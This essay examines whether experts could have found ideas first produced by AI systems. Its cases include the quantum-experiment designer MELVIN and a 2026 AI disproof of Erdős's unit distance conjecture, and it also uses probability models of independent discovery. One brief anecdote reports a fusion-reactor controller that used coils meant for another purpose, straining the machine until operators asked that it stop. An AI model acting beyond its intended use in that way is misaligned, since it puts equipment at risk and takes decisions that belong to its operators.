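# Testing whether experts could have reached an AI's idea without the AI

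## What it means for an idea to be out of human reach

AI systems now produce proofs, algorithms, experimental designs and hypotheses that no person had published before, and experts adopt some of them. An AI-originated idea is one that an AI system produced first and that experts then checked and took up. People often also claim that no human would have found such an idea without the AI. This claim is counterfactual, meaning that it concerns what would have happened if the AI had not produced the idea. Nobody observed that, so the evidence has to be indirect. It includes the history of science, where researchers have often made the same discovery independently, as well as earlier papers that came close to the idea, forecasts, expert opinions, and experiments in which experts attempt the problem without having seen the answer. People mean several different things when they call an idea out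 of human reach, and how much any of this evidence counts depends on which meaning they intend.

The physicist Mario Krenn and the philosopher of science Heather Champion wrote in *Philosophy of Autonomous Science*, a 2026 essay in the journal *Daedalus*, that Krenn's programs for designing physics experiments had discovered setups "that no human physicists could find". Their examples include ways of entangling photons (linking particles of light so that measurements on them are correlated) and designs for gravitational-wave detectors. Later in the essay they make a weaker claim, that there are so many possible setups that people have probably not discovered all the exceptional ones, and they add that Krenn's own research indicates that they have not. The programs' successes show that people had not found these designs, but it would take separate evidence to show that people could not have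 found them.

### Finding and understanding

Experts who take up an idea, check it and build on it show that they can understand it, but this leaves open whether they could have found it without the AI.

Krenn's program MELVIN once returned a setup that he had thought impossible. In his account for *AI Finds A Way* (2026), a collection of researchers' stories about surprising AI behaviour, he said he needed several days of discussion with his doctoral adviser to see how it worked. The setup extended a technique from the early 1990s that Krenn had not known. His group then generalised the idea by hand to many other cases and published a paper whose theoretical idea, Krenn said, none of its authors had invented. The physicists could extend the idea once they understood it, but they had not come up with it themselves. We can't tell from this how long they would have needed to find it without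 MELVIN.

If experts cannot understand an idea, that is some evidence that they could not have reached it by reasoning, but only weak evidence that they could not have found it by trial or luck. Krenn and two colleagues used AI to design gravitational-wave detectors and obtained more than a dozen designs that are, in theory, more sensitive than the human ones. Krenn and Champion report that after half a year of analysis, the team could calculate that the designs worked but could not say why. A physicist who designs by reasoning from principles is unlikely to reason her way to a principle she cannot understand. But people also find things that they do not understand. Duede and Friedman argue in *Epistemic Gaps and the Attribution of (AI) Discovery* that an AI can deserve credit for a discovery without competence in the field, and they cite the case of Jocelyn Bell Burnell. In 1967, as a second-year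 doctoral student, she noticed a recurring irregularity in the output of a radio telescope, and she learned only afterwards that she had discovered the pulsar.

An idea can be new, surprising and important even if we don't know whether people could have reached it without the AI. In *Strong Novelty Regained*, Champion describes "deep ignorance", the state of a researcher who neither believes nor disbelieves a truth, nor suspends judgement on it, because it has never occurred to her. A program removes deep ignorance as soon as it brings the truth to her notice. Champion points out that this doesn't require proof that people had no other way to reach the truth.

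### Four readings of "out of reach"

What a person "could" do depends on which facts one holds fixed. If the only limits are those of the human brain, people can find nearly anything that they can write down. If everyone's actual plans and working hours are fixed as well, they can find only what they were already on course to find. Four choices between and around these extremes give four readings of the claim:

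1. *Absolute*: no human could ever find the idea, with any amount of time and effort.
2. *Actual-effort*: no human would have found it within a stated time, given the effort that people were in fact putting in.
3. *Assigned-expert*: no human would have found it within a stated time even if someone had set suitable experts to work on it.
4. *Unaided*: no human would have found it without a computer search.

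An idea short enough for people to read is almost never out of human reach in the absolute sense. MELVIN's setups are arrangements of standard laboratory components, which a person could have laid out the same way by accident. *Automated Search for new Quantum Experiments* (Krenn, Malik and colleagues, 2015) describes the techniques in them as unfamiliar "but perfectly conceivable". Being absolutely out of reach is a serious possibility only for ideas that exceed human memory or a human lifetime, such as a scientific model too large for anyone to hold in mind.

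The actual-effort reading is the one that matters for judging how much difference an AI made to a field's progress. It needs a stated period, because experts who couldn't reach an idea in a year might reach it in a decade. In Scientific American's *AI Designs Quantum Physics Experiments beyond What Any Human Has Conceived*, Aephraim Steinberg, a physicist who did not work on MELVIN, said that, to his knowledge, nobody had thought of one of its results in the preceding decades, and that people "might never have done" so. He was judging what people did with the effort they spent, but he did not say how many of them had been looking.

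People may also pass over an idea for reasons other than difficulty. A team that included the AI researcher Martin Riedmiller trained a controller to hold the plasma steady in an experimental fusion reactor, and the controller succeeded by using magnetic coils meant for another purpose. *AI Finds A Way* quotes an interview in which Riedmiller said that a human would never have used them that way, because engineers knew it would strain the machine. The physicists who ran the reactor asked the team not to do it again. Riedmiller's "never" describes engineering judgement, and nothing in the story suggests that the engineers were unable to think of using the coils.

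The problem for which Krenn first wrote MELVIN is a small real test of the assigned-expert reading. He and his colleagues wanted a setup that would produce a particular entangled state of three photons. According to Scientific American, they spent weeks at blackboards in late 2013 without success. Krenn recalled that three experimentalists and one theorist had failed for months to find what the program found within hours. They were suitable experts working on exactly this problem, and the setup was out of their reach for months.

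It was out of their reach only as long as they worked by hand. Krenn told APS Physics' *Computer Chooses Quantum Experiments* that he had realised he was only guessing and that a computer could guess much faster, so he wrote the search and let it run overnight. Krenn, Erhard and Zeilinger (2020) report in *Computer-inspired Quantum Experiments* that the first success took roughly five hours on one core of an ordinary processor. They give an example of how large such a search space can be: with 120 choices for each of 15 elements, there are 120<sup>15</sup>, or about 10<sup>31</sup>, possible configurations. No person could go through these one by one, and MELVIN didn't either; it assembled components at random and reported whatever met the criteria. So the unaided reading is plausible here, but the assigned-expert reading fails if the experts may write their own software, because Krenn did.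 The physicist Seth Lloyd told Scientific American that he did not find MELVIN groundbreaking, and compared it with the simulations that chemists have long run on drug molecules before making them.

Some cases therefore depend entirely on whether a program counts as the AI or as the experts' tool. Duede and Friedman distinguish methods that speed up the search for solutions people "in principle can already secure", such as a calculator, from AI systems that cross a gap in knowledge. One of their examples of such a system is FunSearch, in which a language model wrote and rewrote short programs over about a million cycles. It found a new rule for packing items into bins as the items arrive. The rule takes a standard method and adds one correction to the score of one bin. A mathematician could write that correction on a single line, so in principle people could have secured it too. The distinction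 may still help decide who gets the credit, but it does not separate ideas within human reach from ideas beyond it, because "in principle" brings back the absolute reading, under which almost no short idea is beyond reach.

The readings also differ in what they imply about the AI. If the absolute reading were true of an idea, the AI that found it would have a kind of ability that people lack. The assigned-expert reading implies nearly as much when the imagined team is large, well equipped and has decades to work, because lack of effort could not then explain its failure. Where only the actual-effort reading holds, the AI may just have worked on a problem that people had left alone. Where only the unaided reading holds, the AI probably succeeded through speed and persistence, which ordinary software can also supply.

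### Attention and ability

The difference between the actual-effort and assigned-expert readings resembles the distinction philosophers draw between specific and general abilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* gives the example of a trained tennis player who is miles from a court and has no racquet. She has the general ability to serve, since she has done it many times, but lacks the specific ability to serve now. An expert who has the right training but has never looked at a problem is in a similar position, and assigning her to the problem gives her the opportunity she lacked.

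The ability to make a discovery has to be defined as a probability of success for a given amount of trying. On one traditional analysis, a person has an ability if she would succeed on trying. That works for a good player with a racquet, who will serve if she tries, but a good mathematician may try for ten years and fail to solve a problem that she had a fair chance of solving.

That suggests a simple model. Let *a* be attention, the expert effort that people actually spend on a problem, in expert-years per year. Let *p* be the chance of success per expert-year, which reflects the difficulty of the problem and the ability of the people working on it. The discovery rate, which statisticians call the hazard rate, is their product:

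*r* = *a* × *p*

In a short stretch of time d*t*, a problem that is still open has a chance *r* d*t* of falling. The probability *S* that it is still open therefore shrinks according to d*S*/d*t* = −*rS*. If *r* stays constant, the probability that the problem is unsolved after *t* years is

*S*(*t*) = exp(−*rt*)

and the average wait is 1/*r* years. (For small *r*, the rate is almost exactly the chance of a solution in any one year.)

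In a hypothetical example, one specialist works on a problem for two or three weeks a year, although a full year of work would have about a one-in-five chance of solving it. Twenty experts work full time on a second problem, and each has a one-in-two-thousand chance per year of solving it.

| | Neglected problem | Difficult problem |
|---|---|---|
| Attention *a* (expert-years per year) | 0.05 | 20 |
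| Chance of success *p* (per expert-year) | 0.2 | 0.0005 |
| Discovery rate *r* (per year) | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Chance still unsolved after 10 years | 90% | 90% |
| Chance still unsolved after 2 years with five more full-time experts | 13% | 98% |

The neglected problem and the difficult one have the same ten-year history, and the actual-effort reading gives the same verdict on both. Five extra experts would probably solve the neglected problem within two years but would make almost no difference to the difficult one, which would need about 2,000 full-time experts to be solved as quickly. The length of time a problem stayed open gives some information about the product *r*, but not about its two factors separately. Separating them requires a record of who worked on the problem and how hard, which is often difficult to get for an obscure problem.

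In this model, a short failure is also weak evidence that an idea is out of reach. Because *rt* equals *p* times the total effort, the chance that a team fails depends only on *p* and the expert-years it has put in. Suppose that Krenn's four physicists spent a total of one expert-year before he wrote MELVIN. Even if *p* had been as high as 0.5 per expert-year, they would still have failed with probability exp(−0.5), or 61%. Two more expert-years would then have given them a 63% chance of success. Their months without success therefore don't rule out that they would soon have found the setup by hand.

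An AI can raise either factor. More copies, faster hardware and lower cost all add attention, while better judgement about what to try raises *p*, the chance of success per unit of attention. MELVIN did both. It tried far more arrangements than a person could, and it could also store useful arrangements to reuse as building blocks. Without this memory, Krenn and colleagues found one type of target only three times in 250 hours, or about once every 83 hours. With the memory, the program found it in three and a half hours on average. Attention is measured here in computing time, so this roughly 24-fold speedup is a gain in *p*. People also contributed to *p*. When the physicists added one known device to the program's list of components, its search for the three-photon state became about 25 times faster.

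Any such comparison depends on the unit. A machine that guesses quickly looks very able when measured per hour, but it may be no better than a student per guess. Real rates also vary. A new technique in a neighbouring field can suddenly raise *p*, attention shifts with fashion, and twenty experts who all try the same approach count as fewer than twenty independent attempts. These complications change the numbers but do not remove the ambiguity between neglect and difficulty.

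### The missing comparison

A direct test of the actual-effort reading would let the human search continue after the AI succeeded and record when the search ended. In practice, the search stops when the AI's answer becomes public. Solving a solved problem earns little credit, so almost nobody keeps working on it, and anyone who does has probably seen the answer. Even knowing only that a solution exists can help, because people then know which direction is worth their time.

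Suppose an AI solves a problem that people have worked on steadily for twenty years. Statisticians would call the record of human attempts censored, because it ends before the event of interest, a human solution. A discovery rate of 0.05 per year fits that record, since it gives a 37% chance of twenty years without a solution. At that rate, people would have had an even chance of solving the problem within another fourteen years. A rate of 0.0001 per year also fits, but the average wait would then have been ten thousand years. Telling these cases apart would require observing how long people took to find a solution without the AI, which became impossible once the AI's solution was announced.

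Disagreement is therefore likely to continue after the result has been checked. RAND's *We'll Be Arguing for Years* (2025) predicted that some experts would call AI contributions groundbreaking while others dismissed them as obvious, and that it would be hard to assign credit afterwards. The same commentary doubted that an indisputable AI discovery would come soon, but *AI Finds A Way* cites important open problems that AI has since solved on its own. Even so, a correct proof does not show when a person would have proved the theorem.

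Occasionally the human search continues after an AI has produced an idea. The AI Scientist, a system that generates research ideas, runs the experiments and writes the papers, produced hundreds of papers on machine learning. One proposed a way to study "grokking", the sudden improvement that some neural networks show long after they have memorised their training data. *AI Finds A Way* recounts that a human researcher independently published effectively the same idea months later, in more depth and with better execution, so the idea was within human reach. This comparison was possible because the AI's paper had not ended the human search. When experts adopt an AI's idea, they spread it through the field, and the people who might have found it independently read about it instead.

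## A worked case: the 2026 counterexample to Erdős's unit distance conjecture

In May 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its AI models had disproved an 80-year-old conjecture about points in the plane. Some of the mathematicians who checked the proof also wrote about whether people could have found it. One of them had once looked for a counterexample using some of the same ideas and failed.

### The grid and the conjecture

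In 1946, the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart if *n* points are placed anywhere in the plane. Devlin's *AI solves an 80 year-old Erdős problem* gives the example of nine points. With neighboring points one unit apart, a straight row has 8 such pairs and a three-by-three grid has 12. Erdős saw that a grid does better if its spacing is less than one unit, because each point can then be one unit from others in many slanting directions. In an example from Understanding AI's *OpenAI's math breakthrough played to AI's strengths*, the spacing is 1/5, and each point away from the edges is one unit from 12 others because 25 equals both 0² + 5² and 3² + 4². In a second example, the spacing is 1/√65, and the number rises to 16 because 65 equals both 1² + 8² and 4² + 7².

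By choosing the spacing carefully, Erdős obtained at least *n*<sup>1 + *c*/log log *n*</sup> pairs, where *c* is a constant. Since log log *n* grows without limit, though very slowly, the exponent falls towards 1 as *n* increases. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement can avoid this, so that the best possible count is *n*<sup>1 + o(1)</sup>, where o(1) is a quantity that shrinks to zero. He could prove only that the count is at most of order *n*<sup>3/2</sup>. Spencer, Szemerédi and Trotter lowered this to *n*<sup>4/3</sup> in 1984, and no one has lowered the exponent since. In 1982 Erdős offered $300 for a proof or disproof of the conjecture, and later $500.

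OpenAI (2026) announced on 20 May that an internal model had found arrangements with at least *n*<sup>1 + δ</sup> pairs for infinitely many *n*, where δ is a fixed positive number. Any such δ, however small, refutes the conjecture. OpenAI had not built the model specifically for mathematics and was testing it on a collection of Erdős's problems. Nine outside mathematicians then simplified the proof and added their individual comments in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026). This companion paper provides most of the evidence on whether experts could have reached the idea without the AI.

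### From the grid to the counterexample

The new construction generalises Erdős's grid, which is easiest to see by treating the grid points as numbers. The point *a* steps across and *b* steps up becomes the Gaussian integer *a* + *bi*, where *i* is the square root of −1. Its squared distance from the origin is *a*² + *b*², which factors as (*a* + *bi*)(*a* − *bi*). Finding many points at the same distance therefore means finding a whole number *m* with many such factorisations. Some primes split into two factors in the Gaussian integers, such as 5 = (2 + *i*)(2 − *i*) and 13 = (3 + 2*i*)(3 − 2*i*). For *m* = 65, picking one factor from each pair and multiplying them gives four numbers, including (2 + *i*)(3 + 2*i*) = 4 + 7*i*. Rotating these four by quarter-turns gives all 16 grid points at distance √65 from the origin.

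Multiplying *m* by another splitting prime doubles the number of neighbours, but the grid must be at least √*m* steps wide to contain two points that far apart. With the primes 5, 13, 17 and 29, a point has 64 neighbours, but they are 179 steps away. Each new prime is larger than the last, so each doubling requires a larger increase in the number of points. The exponent in Erdős's bound therefore falls towards 1 as the number of points grows.

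The Gaussian integers belong to a number field, formed by adding roots of polynomials, such as *i*, to the ordinary fractions. The degree of a field is the number of fractions needed to specify one of its members, so the Gaussian field has degree two. Adding √3 as well gives members of the form *a* + *bi* + *c*√3 + *di*√3 and raises the degree to four. Each member now has two images in the plane, one with √3 equal to 1.732... and the other with √3 equal to −1.732..., because the two roots obey the same algebra. Together the two images make a point in four-dimensional space, and the members with whole coefficients form a grid there.

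To get back to the plane, the proof takes the grid points whose images all lie within a fixed distance of the origin and keeps only the first image of each. It uses fields in which a number at distance one from zero in one image is at distance one in every image. Adding such a number to a grid point moves each of its images by one unit, so many points stay within the bounds and form pairs one unit apart.

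The mathematician Terence Tao, on his blog What's new, in *A digestion of unit distance constructions* (2026), gives a rough calculation of what a field of higher degree could gain. Take a field of degree *D* and multiply together *t* primes, each of size about *T*. At best, each prime splits into *D* factors, which form *D*/2 mirror-image pairs. Choosing one factor from every pair gives 2<sup>*Dt*/2</sup> numbers at the same distance from zero, and the set of points that contains them has about *n* = *T*<sup>*Dt*/2</sup> members. The number of neighbours per point is then

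2<sup>*Dt*/2</sup> = *n*<sup>log 2 / log *T*</sup>

and the number of pairs is about *n*<sup>1 + log 2 / log *T*</sup>. Both *D* and *t* have dropped out of the exponent, which depends only on the size of the primes. By this formula the gain over 1 would be about 0.15 for primes near 100 and 0.05 for primes near a million.

To enlarge the set, Erdős kept the degree at two and used more primes, so *T* had to rise and the gain shrank to nothing. The decisive step in the proof is that the AI's construction instead keeps the primes fixed and lets the degree grow, so *T* and the gain stay the same however large *n* becomes.

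The rough calculation leaves out two losses. In most fields of high degree, factorisation is not unique, and a combination of prime factors may not correspond to any actual number. These combinations fall into *h* classes, where *h* is finite and is called the class number. By the pigeonhole principle, some class contains at least 1/*h* of the combinations, and dividing the members of that class by one another yields actual numbers at distance one from zero. The number of neighbours therefore falls by a factor of up to *h*. The second loss comes from the discriminant, which measures how thinly the field's whole numbers are spread through the high-dimensional space. If the discriminant grows only exponentially with the degree, so do both losses. The gain also grows exponentially with the degree, and a suitable choice of primes or their powers makes it grow faster than the losses.

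Fields like this are hard to find because the discriminant usually grows faster. In the 1960s Golod and Shafarevich showed how to build infinite towers of fields, each contained in the next, whose discriminants grow slowly enough. By their test, a tower's symmetry group is infinite, and so the tower never stops, if the number of relations among the group's generators is at most a quarter of the square of the number of generators. Requiring a chosen prime to split completely at every level adds one relation. Alon and colleagues give an example with five generators and, once the prime 101 has to split, at most six relations. The limit for five generators is 25/4, or 6.25, so the tower is infinite and the construction works.

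### What already existed

Nearly every part of this argument had appeared elsewhere. Alon and colleagues trace the pigeonhole step to Ellenberg and Venkatesh, who used a similar one to study class groups. Ellenberg and Venkatesh needed the step to produce only one number, whereas the new proof needs a great many. Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna had already built Golod–Shafarevich towers in which infinitely many primes split completely, which is more than the proof requires. Other mathematicians had used the towers to design error-correcting codes and to pack spheres. Those problems concern high-dimensional space, so a high-dimensional lattice is a much more natural thing to try there than for points in the plane.

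The new part was applying all this in the plane while letting the degree go to infinity. Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's work on mathematics, said in Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet* that the model "did not invent something fundamentally new that nobody saw coming".

Arul Shankar, a number theorist among the nine, called the proof very "human" but extremely ingenious. He identified two changes from Erdős's argument. The first, fixing the primes and varying the field, is familiar in arithmetic statistics, a branch of number theory that often counts the fields in which a given prime splits. The second, varying the field along a tower of growing degree, is much less common, especially in a problem whose dimension is fixed. Shankar's judgement is evidence against the idea that the proof was beyond human thought. It is weaker evidence about how soon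 anyone would have combined the two changes, since "human" describes the kind of reasoning and "ingenious" suggests that it is rare.

### Why people had missed it

Noga Alon, a combinatorialist at Princeton who had heard Erdős lecture on the problem, thought it fair to say that every mathematician in combinatorial geometry had thought about it. He wrote that the AI had done "what lots of excellent human researchers tried and failed to do." This appears to be strong evidence that the problem was hard, since it had not simply been neglected.

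However, Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems, thinks most of those researchers' effort probably went into proving the conjecture. They had reason to believe it, because nobody had improved on the grid in decades, and Alon and two colleagues had shown that the conjecture holds for almost every other way of measuring distance in the plane. But the conjecture was false, so only work on a disproof could have succeeded. That work is what counts as attention in the previous section's model, where the discovery rate is attention times the chance of success, and there was little of it. Alon's evidence therefore shows that the problem was famous and hard to settle, but not that a search for counterexamples was hopeless.

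Bloom listed what would have had to come together. A good mathematician would have needed to be:

1. spending significant time on the conjecture;
2. seriously trying to disprove it, although Erdős had often said he believed it;
3. convinced that generalising the grid to other number fields was worth a significant amount of time;
4. familiar enough with class field theory, the part of number theory that deals with such towers, to see that existing results would supply the fields.

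None of these four conditions is extraordinary alone. If one mathematician in ten met each condition, independently of the others, one in ten thousand would meet all four. Specialisation probably makes the combination even rarer, because people who know the problem tend not to know the towers.

Of the nine authors, Shankar and Melanie Matchett Wood, both number theorists, had never come across the problem. Daniel Litt, whom OpenAI asked to check the proof because he knew about Golod–Shafarevich towers, had seen the statement but knew little of its history. Timothy Gowers had thought about the problem a little but never considered trying to disprove it, and he said he lacked the number theory to assess the proof in detail. Bloom knew the problem well, but eleven days after the announcement he wrote in *Sum-product, unit distances, and number fields* (2026) that a month earlier he had not known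 much algebraic number theory. OpenAI picked some of the nine for their expertise in number theory, so they are not a random sample. Still, only one of them, Jacob Tsimerman, describes having looked for a counterexample in number fields.

Bloom's third condition is harder to meet than it looks. Will Sawin, another of the nine, explained in the companion paper why a mathematician who tried other number fields would probably have given up. The natural first attempt is to replace the Gaussian field with another fixed field and then do as Erdős did, using all the suitable primes up to a limit and raising the limit. A version of the prime number theorem describes how common primes are in each field, and its leading term is the same for all of them, so every fixed field gives Erdős's bound again. The smaller terms differ between fields, but they fluctuate, so one field does better at one limit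 and another at the next. These results give no reason to think that the choice of field matters, let alone that one should try a sequence of fields.

Computer experiments would not have helped either. Understanding AI shows a pattern of 1,345 points, built in a similar way to the AI's, with 5,916 unit distances. A square grid has more, 7,632, with only 1,296 points. If one compares only the leading terms of the formulas, the count Sawin later obtained, *n*<sup>1.014</sup> unit distances among *n* points, overtakes Erdős's grid only when *n* has more than 10<sup>20</sup> digits.

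The model got similarly discouraging results. *Rewritten Chain of Thought for the Solution to the Unit Distance Problem*, OpenAI's edited summary of the model's reasoning, shows it trying hypercubes, roots of unity and numbers from fields of fixed degree, none of which beats the grid. It decides that number fields "deserve a closer look" only after many such failures. Shankar noticed that most of the model's reasoning went into building counterexamples, and that it tried and quickly dropped a great many ideas.

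Tsimerman had come closer than anyone else in the group. He had looked for a counterexample using a varying family of number fields of bounded degree, as another mathematician, Boris Alexeev, had suggested, but he made no progress and soon stopped. The approach could not have worked because, as Tao notes, fields of bounded degree never improve on the form of Erdős's bound. Tsimerman wrote that he had also thought of increasing the degree, but that this "is a very scary dynamic and often doesn't work out". One has to decide how large the primes should be, how large a region to take and how much splitting to demand, and it is hard to keep any intuition while all of these vary together.

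### Would the right group have found it?

Wood made the most direct claim about what experts could have done without the AI. She believes that people with the nine authors' level and type of expertise would have found a counterexample if someone had assembled them a month earlier to look for one, and if they had worked for about as long as the authors later spent on the AI's proof. She added that, without that proof, nobody had any particular reason to look for a counterexample or assemble such a group, and that the experts might not have agreed to work on it.

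The first part is a bold claim. According to Scientific American, OpenAI gave the model the problem about two weeks before the announcement. Nine people working full time for two weeks would have put in 18 weeks of work, or about 0.35 expert-years, and the real figure was surely lower. For that much work to give a group a 90% chance of success, the average rate would have to be about 6.6 successes per expert-year. At that rate, a single expert of the right kind, told to look for a counterexample, would need about eight weeks on average.

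Tsimerman's failure does not refute this. If "briefly" means two weeks, which is only a guess, he would have had about a 77% chance of failing even at Wood's high rate. He was also working alone, and nobody had assigned him to find a counterexample. He seems to have stopped because the next step looked like a lot of work and unlikely to succeed, which was sensible for a mathematician with other problems to work on. A group with no other task would have had more reason to take that step.

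His account supports Wood in another way, because it shows that the decisive idea could occur to someone who spent only a little time on the question. Tao describes an intermediate construction, later found with Anthropic's model Claude Mythos, that uses only the square roots of many medium-sized primes. It gives *n*<sup>1 + *c*/log log log *n*</sup> pairs, which clearly beats Erdős's grid but does not refute the conjecture in its usual form. Someone who let the degree grow in this simple way would have seen progress that fixed fields never give, without needing the full theory of towers. Tao could easily imagine people or an AI finding this construction first, as a fairly natural modification of the grid, and then adding the towers to reach the full result.

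On the other hand, Tsimerman had the idea and judged it unpromising. A group of experts could easily have agreed with him, since they would also have known from experience that such attempts usually fail. He found the construction intimidating even for someone who knows what is going on. He also warned that it is tempting to call a finished proof obvious, and Wood had already read the proof when she made her judgment.

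Her imagined group would also have started with part of the answer. It would have known to look for a counterexample, and Gowers, who proposes measuring a proof's difficulty by the hints that experts would need, counts that as a hint. It would also have included the right specialists, whom OpenAI could identify because it already had the proof. Someone assembling a team in April 2026 might well have filled it with geometers. There is some evidence that a little direction can help AI a lot. Understanding AI reports that Xiao Ma, a postdoctoral researcher at the University of Michigan, got GPT-5.5, an already public model, to disprove the conjecture with a small hint, whereas OpenAI's internal model succeeded in only about half of its attempts even when allowed the most computing. We can't infer from either result how people would have done.

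The second part of Wood's claim, that nothing would have prompted the search, is mostly right but slightly too strong. Alexeev had suggested looking for a counterexample in number fields, and a suitable expert had taken up the suggestion, so the discovery rate, though low, was not zero.

The absolute reading of "out of reach" fails here. Victor Wang, another of the nine, noted that the simplified argument takes a few pages for a reader with one or two semesters of graduate number theory, and people had invented all of its main tools. The unaided reading also fails, because the proof does not rest on a computer search. The actual-effort reading is well supported over a few years, because people were doing little to disprove the conjecture. It is much less certain over several decades, because two mathematicians had already begun to look in the right area.

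Under the assigned-expert reading, the answer depends on what the experts are told to do. Experts told only to settle the conjecture would probably have spent most of their time trying to prove it, as their predecessors had, and could have failed for years. A group of number theorists told to find a counterexample would have had a fair chance of finding one within months, though Wood's estimate of a few weeks seems too optimistic given how Tsimerman's attempt went.

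### Improvements after the announcement

People improved the proof very quickly once they had it. OpenAI's original paper, *Planar Point Sets with Many Unit Distances*, gave no value for δ and required several primes to split in the tower. After reading it, Sawin saw that one prime was enough. The version in the companion paper gives a δ of about 6 × 10<sup>−38</sup>. Sawin's *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem* (2026) then sharpened every step and raised δ to 0.014, in time for OpenAI to mention it in its announcement. The online record *Erdős unit distance exponent* lists δ as 0.0318 on 21 May and 0.0358 by about 25 May.

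By the end of May, Bloom, Sawin and two others had used similar fields to disprove another of Erdős's conjectures, on sums and products of real numbers. In June a team of AI systems took one working day to turn a one-page argument by L. Alpöge into a computer-checked proof, *The uniform-constant Erdős unit-distance conjecture is false*. The argument refutes only the sharper form in which Erdős first stated the unit distance conjecture, but it needs much less number theory.

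The speed of these improvements shows that the people who made them understood the idea and that the necessary expertise existed, but not that they would soon have found the proof themselves. By then they knew that the conjecture was false, which fields to use and which quantities to adjust. Far more people were working on the construction than had ever looked for a counterexample, and AI helped with several of the improvements, including the values of 0.0318 and 0.0358, which both came from work with ChatGPT. Progress had also become easier to measure. Anyone who changed a set of primes or tightened an estimate could recalculate δ and see whether it had gone up, while people who tried one fixed field after another before May 2026 would have got Erdős's bound every time.

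## How often discoveries are made independently

Isaac Newton and Gottfried Leibniz developed calculus independently, and Charles Darwin and Alfred Wallace both arrived at evolution by natural selection. Sociologists call such a discovery a multiple, and a discovery with only one known finder a singleton. If most discoveries are multiples, a person would probably also have found an idea that an AI found first. This argument doesn't require judging the idea itself, which makes it attractive for cases like the unit distance construction, where anyone who knows the proof may find it hard to say how difficult it was to find. But it assumes that AI systems' ideas are like the discoveries in the historical record, and there are good reasons to doubt that.

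### Lists of multiples

In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published *Are inventions inevitable?*, which lists some 150 discoveries and inventions that more than one person had made independently. *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, by the sociologist Robert Merton (1963), describes the hypothesis that such cases suggest, which is that discoveries become virtually inevitable when the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and an appreciable number of investigators turn their attention to the problem. Merton noted that this hypothesis was itself an example, because people had kept rediscovering it for at least a century and a half. Since attention is one of the two conditions, the hypothesis gives no reason to expect a second finder in an area where hardly anyone was working.

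In an earlier paper, *Singletons and Multiples in Scientific Discovery* (1961), Merton analysed 264 discoveries that had each been made independently by more than one person. All the discoverers got there within a year of one another in only about a fifth of these cases, and they were spread over ten years or more in about a third. So even when someone else did make the same discovery, it might have come a decade later.

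In *How common is independent discovery?*, a review of the research, the economist Matt Clancy objects that lists like Ogburn and Thomas's show only that multiples are possible. The compilers collected examples but did not sample from all discoveries and count how many had a second finder, so their lists would look the same even if singletons outnumbered multiples by a hundred to one.

### The Poisson model

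The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton used probability theory to get round the missing singletons. He also spent a decade collecting multiples by hand and found 1,434, the largest such collection, as Li, Lin and Wu recount in *Is Science Inevitable?* (2025). In the model, many people might find a given idea, each with a small and independent chance of doing so. The number of finders *N* then follows a Poisson distribution:

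P(*N* = *k*) = *e*<sup>−μ</sup> μ<sup>*k*</sup> / *k*!

Here μ is the average number of human finders per idea within some period, and the average includes ideas that nobody finds. If μ = 1, the ideas divide up as follows:

| Human finders | Share of all ideas | Share of the ideas that people find |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | – |
| One | 37% | 58% |
| Two | 18% | 29% |
| Three or more | 8% | 13% |

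So 58% of human discoveries are singletons and 42% are multiples. In this model, the chance that at least one person would also have found an AI's idea is 1 − *e*<sup>−1</sup>, or 63%. This is higher than the 42% share of multiples because the AI is outside the human pool, so its success doesn't change the number of human finders.

The two percentages differ because one is a share of discoveries and the other is a share of finders. Among a thousand ideas with μ = 1, people make about a thousand finds, where a discovery with three finders counts as three finds. About 368 of these finds are by people who were alone in finding their idea, and the other 632 are by people whose idea was also found by somebody else. A randomly chosen human finder therefore has a 63% chance that somebody else found the same thing, and so does the AI.

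All this depends on the Poisson model being right about singletons, which the lists leave out. One can check the model against the multiples, because it predicts that the ratio of triples to pairs is μ/3, the ratio of quadruples to triples is μ/4, and so on. Merton's 264 multiples comprised 179 pairs, 51 triples, 17 quadruples, 6 quintuples and 11 larger groups. Each ratio should give about the same μ, but the triples and pairs give 0.85, the quadruples and triples give 1.33, and the quintuples and quadruples give 1.76. The last estimate rests on very few cases, but the excess of large groups is hard to attribute to chance, because with μ = 1 the model predicts fewer than one group of six or more in a list of this length, and Merton's had 11.

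Li and colleagues found the same pattern in a much larger set of data, more than 40 million journal articles published between 1900 and 2020. They identified multiples through citations, using a measure called the disruption index:

*D* = (*N*<sub>i</sub> − *N*<sub>j</sub>) / (*N*<sub>i</sub> + *N*<sub>j</sub> + *N*<sub>k</sub>)

For a given article, *N*<sub>i</sub> is the number of later papers that cite it but none of its references, *N*<sub>j</sub> is the number that cite both, and *N*<sub>k</sub> is the number that cite only the references. A high score means that later papers tend to cite the article without citing the work it built on. Li and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the article has displaced its most-cited reference as the standard treatment of the same problem. Among 12,564 articles with at least 100 citations and a score above 0.2, they treated those that had displaced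 the same reference as independent instances of one discovery.

Very large groups were much more common among the resulting groups than in a Poisson distribution. The same was true of Merton's list, Simonton's list and a set of 880 multiples from the Protein Data Bank, an archive of the structures of biological molecules. Li and colleagues conclude that Merton's mathematics was wrong but he was right to call discoveries inevitable.

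However, their matching is loose, because two articles can displace the same earlier work with quite different ideas. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing count as a multiple because both displaced a 1931 paper by Kurt Gödel, but Church used a formal calculus of functions, and Turing imagined a machine that reads and writes symbols on a tape. If an AI had come up with Turing's machine, Church's work would show that people could have reached an equivalent result, but not that they would have thought of the machine. Li and colleagues report that high-scoring articles and their top references share a field 62% of the time, against 1.5% for random pairs, but the fields are as broad as molecular biology.

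Another of their examples, the double helix of DNA, raises the problem of shared sources. James Watson and Francis Crick displaced an incorrect model by Linus Pauling and Robert Corey, and so did Rosalind Franklin and Raymond Gosling. But Watson and Crick had seen some of Franklin's X-ray data before they published, so the two pairs were not independent. A shared source matters less when it is an ordinary publication that everybody in the field can read. Church and Turing had both read Gödel, but others could still have used Gödel's paper if either man had never existed.

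The index can also miss real multiples when one of two simultaneous papers cites the other, according to *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* (2025). Later researchers then tend to cite both, and the formula counts those citations as evidence that the field still relies on older work.

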